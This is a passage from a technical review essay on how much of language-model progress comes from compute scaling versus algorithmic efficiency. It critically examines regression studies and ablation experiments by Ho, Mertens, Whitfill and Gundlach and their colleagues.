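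Ho and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given perplexity halves every 6.1 months in this version, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining the different versions gives 7.5 months, which they round to "approximately every 8 months", with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. The compute needed therefore falls about threefold per year, with an interval of about 1.5-fold to 64-fold. They are sceptical of the fast end of this interval, and they base their 22,000-fold extrapolation on the central figure.

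The first preprint estimated 8.4 months for the preferred version, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Before publication, the team rechecked the data, corrected errors, and combined a wider range of formulas so that the interval would better reflect the uncertainty about which formula is right.

The treatment of repeated text matters more than either change. Many early models went over a small dataset many times, in some papers between 100 and 1,000 times. The main analysis counts each token once, however often the model saw it. If D instead counts every token the model processed, the halving time drops to 3.0 months. If one also assumes a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report the number, it drops to 1.7 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress. Discounting repeated passes gives 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on the same assumption. Ho and colleagues have a fair reason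 not to count all tokens equally, since a model learns less from text it has already seen. But repeated passes still use compute. A model that went over its data 100 times used 100 times the compute given by 6 × parameters × dataset size, so the study's inputs don't quite match the physical compute that developers paid for.

Ho and colleagues also made a more direct check, without a formula, by comparing the training compute of later models that matched the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019. The compute needed to match it halved every 11.7 months, and for a second reference model it halved every 16.6 months. Both halving times lie within the wide interval but are well above the central estimate, which implies slower progress. The method uses very few models and its result depends on the choice of reference model, so it is weak evidence against the faster rate.

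### Shares of the improvement in perplexity

The team then used the preferred version to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read a text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved RNN. The transformer in the table is an early one from 2018.

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Data efficiency |
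|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 2012 | LSTM | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| RNN, 2012 | Transformer | 48.1% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| RNN, 2012 | GPT-2 | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| RNN, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| RNN, 2012 | Gopher | 54.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-2 | 72.1% | 16.1% | 12.1% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
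| LSTM, 2016 | Gopher | 68.8% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

The study's best-known result, that compute scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%, comes from an analysis of this kind. The first row falls just outside this range, because more parameters and more data together account for 57% there. The range is the same as in the first preprint, although some of the shares behind it changed. For example, the algorithmic share of the gain from the RNN to GPT-2 was 24.6% in the preprint and is 32.9% in the published version.

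Ho and colleagues describe these shares as "for illustrative purposes only", since they come from the single best-fitting values and have no uncertainty intervals. Those intervals would be wide, because the halving time could be 2 months or 22.

"Scaling" in this study means increasing both parameters and training text. The image study measured compute and data separately, so its headline range for compute looks much lower. If we add its compute and data shares, scaling accounts for 29% to 75% of the improvement in image classifiers. That range overlaps with the language result, though scaling's share still tends to be larger for language models.

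In the table, all algorithmic progress is attributed to more efficient use of data, because the estimated progress in using parameters was close to zero. In the image study, by contrast, progress in using compute explained four to eleven times as much of the improvement as progress in using data. This contrast is weak evidence of a real difference. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a high estimate for one yearly rate tended to come with a low estimate for the other. The combined effect of the two rates is statistically significant, but neither rate is significant alone. "Data efficiency" also includes gains from better text, which the formula can't distinguish from better use of the same text.

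This may partly explain why algorithms have a smaller share in this table than in the team's estimate of effective compute, where their share is about 42%. When converting to compute, the team counts a doubling of effective data as equal to a doubling of effective parameters. But in the fitted formula, doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term by 5.6%, while doubling the data lowers the data term by 2.1%. So growth in model size will often reduce predicted perplexity more than the same growth in data efficiency.

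### Why the algorithmic share fell

Algorithms account for 43.8% of the improvement from the 2012 RNN to the 2016 LSTM, but only 5.0% of the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2. Ho and colleagues consider three explanations for the decline. Developers may have increased compute faster than algorithms improved, especially after GPT-2 drew attention to scaling. The transformer may have been a large one-off gain, followed by smaller ones. Or algorithmic innovation may have slowed in general.

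They prefer the first. If either of the others were right, efficiency should have improved more slowly after the transformer arrived. To test this, they let the rate of progress change at the start of a given year and tried every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, by a large amount for 2017 and usually by a marginal amount for the other years. This is some evidence against a slowdown, but they warn that the test has little statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate one.

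As further support, a footnote gives average compute growth of 2% a year between the RNN and GPT-2 and 9% a year between the transformer and GPT-3. Those units can't be right, because the same paper puts the doubling time of compute at six months.

The shares can't help to choose between the explanations. The preferred formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate every year, so the table could not show a slowdown in innovation even if one had happened. A low algorithmic share means only that inputs grew a lot in the time between two models. The 2018 transformer appeared in September and GPT-2 the following February. Five months of progress at the assumed rate added little, while OpenAI trained a much bigger model on far more text. The algorithmic share would have been 5.0% whether or not GPT-2 contained an important new algorithm.

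This also explains why the algorithmic share doesn't always fall. Measured from the 2018 transformer, it rises from 5.0% for GPT-2 to 12.9% for Gopher, which came out almost three years later. The share falls mainly when we choose a later starting model, going from the RNN to the LSTM to the transformer. Later starting points also have lower algorithmic shares in the image study.

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion, which they estimated at 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with scale, this reduction is equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute for a model at the 2024 frontier (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). That would be about 23% of all algorithmic gains over nine years. The estimate could be too low, because the benchmarks mostly don't test the transformer's ability to use long passages of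 text and the architecture may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively.

### Date and scale rise together

Later models are usually larger, so the effect of scale can show up in a regression as an effect of the date, especially if good methods become more valuable as models grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which the field moves from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the scale of training. In this example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. According to the essay, the regression would then show another tenfold algorithmic improvement after 2018, even though no algorithm improved in that period.

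*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress. The compute of notable models has grown at a steady rate, so gains that depend on compute look like progress over time.

Ho and colleagues did look for such effects by letting the scaling exponents improve over time. A version in which this was the only form of progress predicted about as badly as versions with no progress, and they concluded that the effect was negligible in their data. But about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and GPT-3 and Gopher are well above that range, so an advantage that becomes large only at their scale would be difficult to detect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published at the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues still assume that progress is the same at every scale, because they lack the data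 to test this.

### Perplexity is not usefulness

Perplexity suits a study covering this many years because researchers have reported it for decades, and benchmarks of reasoning or coding would have been useless for evaluating a 2012 RNN. It also connects directly to the scaling laws. But it measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia and newspaper articles, which is fairly different from what people want from a chatbot.

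Some changes lower perplexity a lot but have little to do with general ability. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, without enlarging the dataset, lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change is equivalent to almost four years of progress. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered an LSTM's perplexity by 30%. The yearly reduction in loss from longer context (the preceding text a model can use) may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

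The team expects most of these differences to act as noise, and its checks partly support this. The halving time is 5.7 months, close to the main result, when the analysis includes only the models trained on the benchmark's own training text (about 85% of them), and 5.5 months when it adjusts for vocabulary size. But if evaluation habits had drifted over the years in ways that improved scores, the drift would appear in the regression as algorithmic progress.

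Perplexity can also understate progress. Developers pay experts to write training examples in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that such data probably improve benchmark scores and practical use but have little effect on perplexity. The same is true of most post-training, which Ho and colleagues leave out. They also exclude models that retrieve documents or learn from a larger model. Their estimate of 5% to 40% is therefore the share of improvement in text prediction that came from pretraining algorithms. Algorithmic work as a whole could well have contributed a larger share of the improvement that users noticed by 2023. Mertens and colleagues later studied the benchmark scores of released models, which include the effects of post-training.

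## Regression studies of released language models since 2022

Mertens and colleagues studied the benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked whether leading companies owe their position to having more compute or to a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary methods that get more out of the same compute.

### Compute, date and developer

The study uses scores on MMLU-Pro, rescaled so that random guessing earns zero and then converted to log-odds. The fitted formula is

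log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term represents progress that all developers share, and takes a different value in each of three periods of nine to twelve months. Ten major developers each have their own term. The rest are grouped into small, medium and large developers, with one term for each group. The model term is the residual. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because training compute doesn't include the computation they use while answering.

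By this formula, ten times the compute raises a score from 30% to 49%. To convert any other term to compute, we divide it by 0.79 and raise 10 to the result. The term for the latest period is 0.69, so a given score needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times, less compute than in the first period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate from perplexity.

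The 7.5-fold estimate is not very reliable. The term for the middle period is 0.70, so all of the measured progress came early, although the standard errors are too large to conclude that progress then stopped. The same regression on the 122 models from major developers implies only a 2.2-fold gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Splitting those models at the median training compute gives gains of 1.7-fold for the smaller half and 51-fold for the larger half. The slope for compute is 1.10 in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger.

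Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers' models. These figures are not higher partly because many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, on which 770 entries in the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data are built. They usually gave each version its base model's count, so two versions can have the same compute in the data but very different scores, and the regression leaves that difference in the residual.

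### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

To explain progress at the frontier, the study compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). The right-hand column shows each contribution converted into compute.

| Component | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 | 5,000-fold increase |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | 7.5-fold increase |
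| Developer | +0.3 | 2.2-fold increase |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | 50-fold decrease |
| Total | +2.5 | 1,700-fold increase |

The scaling figure is the slope (0.79) times the growth in compute (3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP). The developer figure is the difference between OpenAI's term (0.81) and Meta's (0.54). OpenAI's term has a standard error of 0.69, so the developer contribution of +0.3 could easily be zero.

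The model-specific term of −1.3 is larger in magnitude than the two algorithmic gains combined. Most of it comes from the older model, Llama 2 70B, which scored 0.87 above the formula's prediction for a Meta model of its size and date. The rest comes from GPT-4.5, which scored 0.47 below the prediction for an OpenAI model. The contribution from scaling exceeds the total gain partly because the comparison starts from a model that did unusually well for its compute. If both models had scored as predicted, the gain would have been 3.9 and scaling would account for 75% of it.

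### Shares of a level, a change and a variance

Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Scaling's share of the top model's score rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. Each percentage is a share of the model's score above a chosen starting point, not of the improvement from one top model to the next. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a hypothetical model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP by a small developer in the first period. Llama 2 then scores 6.1 units above that model, 4.7 of them from scaling, and GPT-4.5 scores 8.6 units above it, 7.6 of them from scaling. If the starting point is 10²¹ FLOP instead, the shares fall to 62% and 84%.

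Most of the 88% therefore reflects the gap between GPT-4.5 and a tiny model, including the increase in compute from the tiny model to Llama 2 70B. The share of the change between the two models is 2.9/2.5, or about 115%. Neither figure conflicts with the 32%, which describes differences among hundreds of models, many with the same compute. If the compute figures are right, the 115% is the relevant figure for where progress at the frontier came from.

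### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took the model's parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that estimates them for closed models, and warn that the site's figures are very uncertain. The resulting compute estimate, 10^27.6 or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks much too high.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's cost implies about 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute if the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. The top of the estimate is 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 165 days, which would perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP even at full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released months after GPT-4.5, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the expected cost of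 training GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.

A separate mid-2025 Epoch AI table of large models lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table uses the study's coefficients and changes only GPT-4.5's compute.

| GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Scaling | Model-specific | Scaling's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | Mertens and colleagues | +2.9 | −1.3 | 115% |
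| 4 × 10²⁶ | Ten times lower, within the hardware range | +2.1 | −0.5 | 84% |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | Low end of the hardware range | +1.7 | −0.1 | 65% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's table | +1.5 | +0.1 | 59% |

Scaling remains the largest contributor in every row, but it explains the entire gain only with the least plausible figure. The coefficients would probably change too. If outsiders overestimate the compute of the largest closed models, a regression will underestimate how much extra compute helps at that scale. This could be one reason the slope is so much lower among large models, and correcting the overestimate would restore some of scaling's share.

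For GPT-4.5, in the last row, and several other closed models, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute comparably efficient models with known compute needed to reach the same scores. This method assumes ordinary efficiency, so it can't show whether GPT-4.5 was unusually efficient. The near-zero model-specific term in the last row is therefore weak evidence that the compute estimate is right. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). Epoch did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because later models need less compute for the same score, so the estimate would have been too high.

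Errors of this size are common in the data behind all such studies. Epoch AI labels a compute figure in its database "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30. Using the slope estimated by Mertens and colleagues, a factor of 30 in compute corresponds to a change of almost 1.2 in log-odds, more than shared and developer-specific progress contributed together.

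### A check without the estimated models

Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures come from LifeArchitect.AI. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%. They report contributions of +1.5 from scaling, +0.7 from shared progress, −0.3 from the developer and −0.7 from the model itself, and conclude that scaling is still the main source of frontier gains.

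The published figures contain a mistake. The four parts add up to +1.2, but the table gives the total as +2.5 and the two scores imply +1.8. The +2.5 may be left over from the comparison with GPT-4.5. If the scaling figure is right, scaling accounts for about 80% of the true gain.

But the scaling figure also looks wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the 6ND estimate (six times parameters times training tokens) with all of the parameters included. Only the active parameters do the computing, and counting just those gives 10^24.5 FLOP. Scaling then contributes about +0.5, roughly a quarter of the gain, and the rest comes from shared, developer-specific or model-specific improvements.

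The leading models GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 came out about two months apart, but most of GPT-4.5's improvement over Llama 2 70B came from compute, while most of DeepSeek-V3's came from methods and data. Any single percentage for compute's share of frontier progress between 2023 and 2025 therefore depends on which model is chosen to represent the frontier.

Changing the benchmark matters less. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, scaling accounts for 73% of the top score, compared with 75% on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress is equivalent to 11 times the compute, up from 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro, and developers' own methods also count for somewhat more. Individual models differ much more in efficiency. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 186 times the compute of one at the 90th percentile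 to get the same score, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers specifically targeted mathematics.

Including the ten reasoning models they had left out makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scaling still contributes the most.

### Reaching an old score with less compute

The same regression attributes most of the progress below the frontier to algorithms. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute any major developer had used to train a model that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro. It fell by a factor of 50, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The reduction in compute lowered the score by 1.4 units of log-odds, but progress shared across developers raised it by 0.7 and Nvidia's advantage over Google raised it by 0.8, so the newer model scored slightly higher, 18.0% against 16.6%.

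Nvidia, however, made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then using distillation to restore most of what the smaller network had lost. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the distillation, and the original model took far more compute than Flan-UL2. The 50-fold reduction in compute is real for a developer that already has the larger model, but some of it comes from not counting the compute used to train that model. Microsoft's advantage, the second largest in the study at 60 times the efficiency of small developers, may have a similar explanation, because its Phi models were trained partly on text written by other language models.

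When Mertens and colleagues include small developers, the reduction grows from 50-fold to about 8,000-fold. Over a little more than two years, these factors equal about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Selection probably explains part of the larger figure. The smallest of several hundred successful models is likely to have been unusually efficient, tuned towards the benchmark, or listed in the dataset with too little compute. Such extremes will appear more often as more developers release models, even if the typical method doesn't improve.

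### Separating compute from algorithmic quality

Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope for compute from models by many developers, whose methods may also have differed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which appeared in late 2025, Ho and colleagues took the slope from families of models instead. Within each family, Meta used the same algorithms and data and varied the amount of compute, so better methods can't explain why the larger models score higher. The formula is

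capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where capability is a model's place on the scale that joins 38 benchmarks. The slope k comes from the families, and b is then a model's algorithmic quality, the capability left over after subtracting what its compute would provide. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

This method gives quite different rates of progress, depending on which families supply the slope and which models one follows over time:

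| Families used for k | k | Models followed | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 | 0.168 | Most capable at release | 6× |
| LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 | 0.168 | Highest b at release | 9× |
| LLaMA 3.1 only | 0.12 | Most capable at release | 20× |
| None (all models together) | 0.22 | Most capable at release | 2.7× |
| None (all models together) | 0.22 | Highest b at release | 3.5× |

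The estimate rises from 6 to 9 when we follow the most efficient models rather than the most capable ones. A company can build the most capable model by spending more on an ordinary method, but a model can set a record for b only by getting more from its compute. The ninefold rate is also more sensitive to errors, because a model will appear to set a record if outsiders have underestimated its compute.

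The estimate of 20 comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, whose flatter slope means that more of the progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why this family differs and trust its estimate less, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Each of the three families has only four models, all from one company. Across the families, the intervals for the most capable models run from 1 to 50, so the central estimate of 6 is rough.

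They also estimated progress without fitting a slope, by grouping models of similar capability and measuring how fast the lowest training compute in each group fell. The median was about 10-fold a year, but individual groups ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. Such estimates can be fragile. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued every month for a year, the improvement would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

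Reasoning models complicate the comparison with Mertens and colleagues. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The formula counts only training compute, so b, the term for algorithmic progress, also includes whatever these models gain by computing longer at inference. This could explain some of the difference between the two studies' estimates of roughly 3.5-fold and 6-fold a year.

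### MIRI's faster estimate

MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year, mentioned earlier, is based on Epoch AI's compute figures and scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark from Artificial Analysis. MIRI did not assume a formula for how capability depends on compute. For each capability level, it drew a line through the training runs that each reached that level with less compute than any before, which gave a rate of progress. The median rate is 16-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves about every three months. A weighted average gives 60-fold, or a halving every two months, but the weights are subjective judgements about which levels to trust.

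One would expect this method to give a high rate, because it measures catch-up progress and includes post-training, which the older threefold estimate excludes. It also counts distilled models and reasoning models. Later models may be better tuned to well-known benchmarks, or may have seen some of the questions in training. With so few models on each line, the result for a single level can be extreme. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI mentions one that implies 30,000-fold progress a year.

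Even so, there is fairly wide agreement that three is too low for catch-up progress. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accepts that it is faster than that.

### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

All of these estimates compare models whose developers chose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this choice can badly bias the results. His example is the 2024 study of perplexity by Ho and colleagues, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some developers have better methods than others, and those who are ahead probably know it from small experiments before they decide how much compute to use for a large run.

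Whitfill keeps only the data term of the scaling law. With D for the amount of training data and t for the year, the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

where ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. The regression can't observe ε, so if developers with better methods also use more data, it credits data with the effect of both. The estimate of β comes out too high and that of algorithmic progress too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the errors go the other way.

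Either pattern is plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both collecting data and designing algorithms, but a company that can lead the market with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a huge one. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the perplexity study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

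He compares exponents for evidence on the direction. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while the perplexity study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean the study overstates the logarithmic rate of progress about ninefold, and efficiency would be growing only 1.13-fold a year instead of threefold. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI.

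The ninefold figure is almost certainly too high, and Whitfill offers it only as a first pass. Under his equations, selection could explain the whole gap only if a developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries used the data nearly eight times less efficiently. The two exponents also come from different formulas. The 0.37 describes how fast loss falls towards its floor, L∞, whereas the perplexity study's preferred formula has no floor, which makes the exponent smaller. Kaplan and colleagues, who also left out the floor, found an exponent of about 0.095 for data in controlled experiments. Using 0.095 instead of 0.37 lowers the overstatement to 2.4-fold, which would still reduce threefold growth to about 1.6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap between the exponents to the scale of the models in their data.

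Ho still believes that efficiency grows several-fold a year, partly because different methods point to similar rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods use data on models whose developers chose the compute. His comparison of two models with about the same training compute is more direct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, which he converts into 2- to 5-fold efficiency growth a year. Ho also lists Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's own statistical estimate of threefold growth a year, with an interval from 2- to 40-fold.

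The later studies deal with part of the problem. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope within model families, which keeps differences between developers out of it. When they fitted one line to all models instead, k rose from 0.168 to 0.22, as we would expect if larger models also tend to be built with better methods. Some of that rise comes from later models being larger, because the single line ignores dates. Even with the right slope, the choice of which models to follow over time can still introduce selection bias.

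Mertens and colleagues instead gave major developers their own terms in the regression, which controls for any advantage that a company keeps throughout the period. But 687 of the 809 models come from other developers, which share three terms. A fixed term also cannot account for a company that improves faster than its rivals or saves its best methods for its largest training run. If companies do save their best methods in this way, the regression attributes to compute some of the progress that came from better algorithms.

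Whitfill suggests looking for events that change how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, if it didn't also delay research. Neither of the later studies uses such an event. He also suggests setting compute and algorithms by experiment, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* does with small models.

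## Training experiments: algorithms whose gains depend on compute

In an experiment, the researcher decides how much compute each method gets, so a developer's choices can't bias the comparison. But hardly anyone can afford to train large models just to compare methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (ICML 2026), Hans Gundlach and colleagues used very small models to investigate which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for language models.

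### Taking a modern transformer apart

They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from current components. They replaced one component at a time with an older version (an ablation) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a poor loss, but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
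| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes except the optimiser gives 3.55×. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted those components together, producing what they call the Retro Transformer, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one. Multiplying the gains of the modern transformer over an LSTM gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The LSTM comparison includes the same component changes, and their overlap explains nearly all of the shortfall.

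An ablation can exaggerate a component's value because the rest of the design has come to depend on it. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in a Model T. The amount of overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Multiplication overstates the gain in either case.

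*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier developers regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Multiplying several years of these improvements together would overstate the total gain if they overlap like the components in these experiments.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each type. They took the lowest possible loss to be 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

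- modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- Retro Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the components that distinguish them give about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute grows. An LSTM needs 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, the level used in the ablations, which is 3.4 above the floor. It needs 29 times as much to get within 2.5 of the floor. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2017, the ratio is about 77. By these curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by roughly 2.4.

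Because this advantage varies with compute, the paper defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) rather than a single number. The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C.

Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's also brings larger gains at larger scales. Under Kaplan's rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, whereas Chinchilla's rule calls for roughly equal growth. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of training models. They put the model size and token count from Kaplan's rule into the Chinchilla loss formula, then calculated how much compute a run following Chinchilla's rule would need to reach the same loss. By their equation, the switch saves almost no compute near 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7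 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

The paper puts these pieces together at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
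| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

"Everything else" is close to the measured 1.33× multiplied by a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they set out to explain. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolated slope could account for the difference.

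At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a gain of about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would provide over ten years. A researcher with a small budget would therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the paper, which gave larger totals, to examine what would have happened with compute held fixed. In that version, efficiency rises 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if training runs keep growing, doubling about every 7 months. If they stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rises only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so a field that already had transformers would have made much less progress.

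### The measured rate depends on the baseline

Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same method, but increases the compute in line with the historical trend. The model's algorithmic efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. But its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×.

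Both measurements are valid. The 63% describes how fast the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as the company's training runs get larger. It doesn't measure how fast researchers invent better algorithms, or show that next year's methods will improve on today's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could keep measuring rapid progress against an old baseline without improving on their current models.

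### Dividing a gain that needs both factors

Scale dependence also changes how credit should be divided between compute and algorithms. Suppose compute grows a million-fold, and a new method is worth 6× at the old scale and 1,000× at the new one. These round numbers are close to what the paper gives for replacing LSTMs with well-balanced transformers. The old method would need 10⁹ times the original compute to match the final model, so the total gain is nine factors of ten.

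| Order | Compute | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 67% | 33% |
| New method first | 91% | 9% |
| Shapley average | 79% | 21% |

If compute is counted first, it contributes six of the nine factors of ten, and the method contributes the other three. If the method is counted first, it contributes only 0.78 factors of ten (a 6× gain). Compute then contributes the remaining 8.22, because more compute also increases the gain from the method.

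On a log scale, the million-fold increase in compute accounts for 67% of the total gain and the method's 1,000× improvement for 33%. This split implicitly counts compute first, because it uses the method's value at the larger scale. The dispute is over how to credit the rise in the method's value from 6× to 1,000×, which makes up about a quarter of the total gain on the same log scale and requires both the method and the larger scale.

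The paper's own totals give a similar answer. If efficiency gains are 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is 63% when counted before the efficiency gains and 87% when counted after them. The Shapley share is 75%. Ho and colleagues' trend lines, which assume the same efficiency gain at every scale, gave 58%.

### Methods for small runs and methods for large ones

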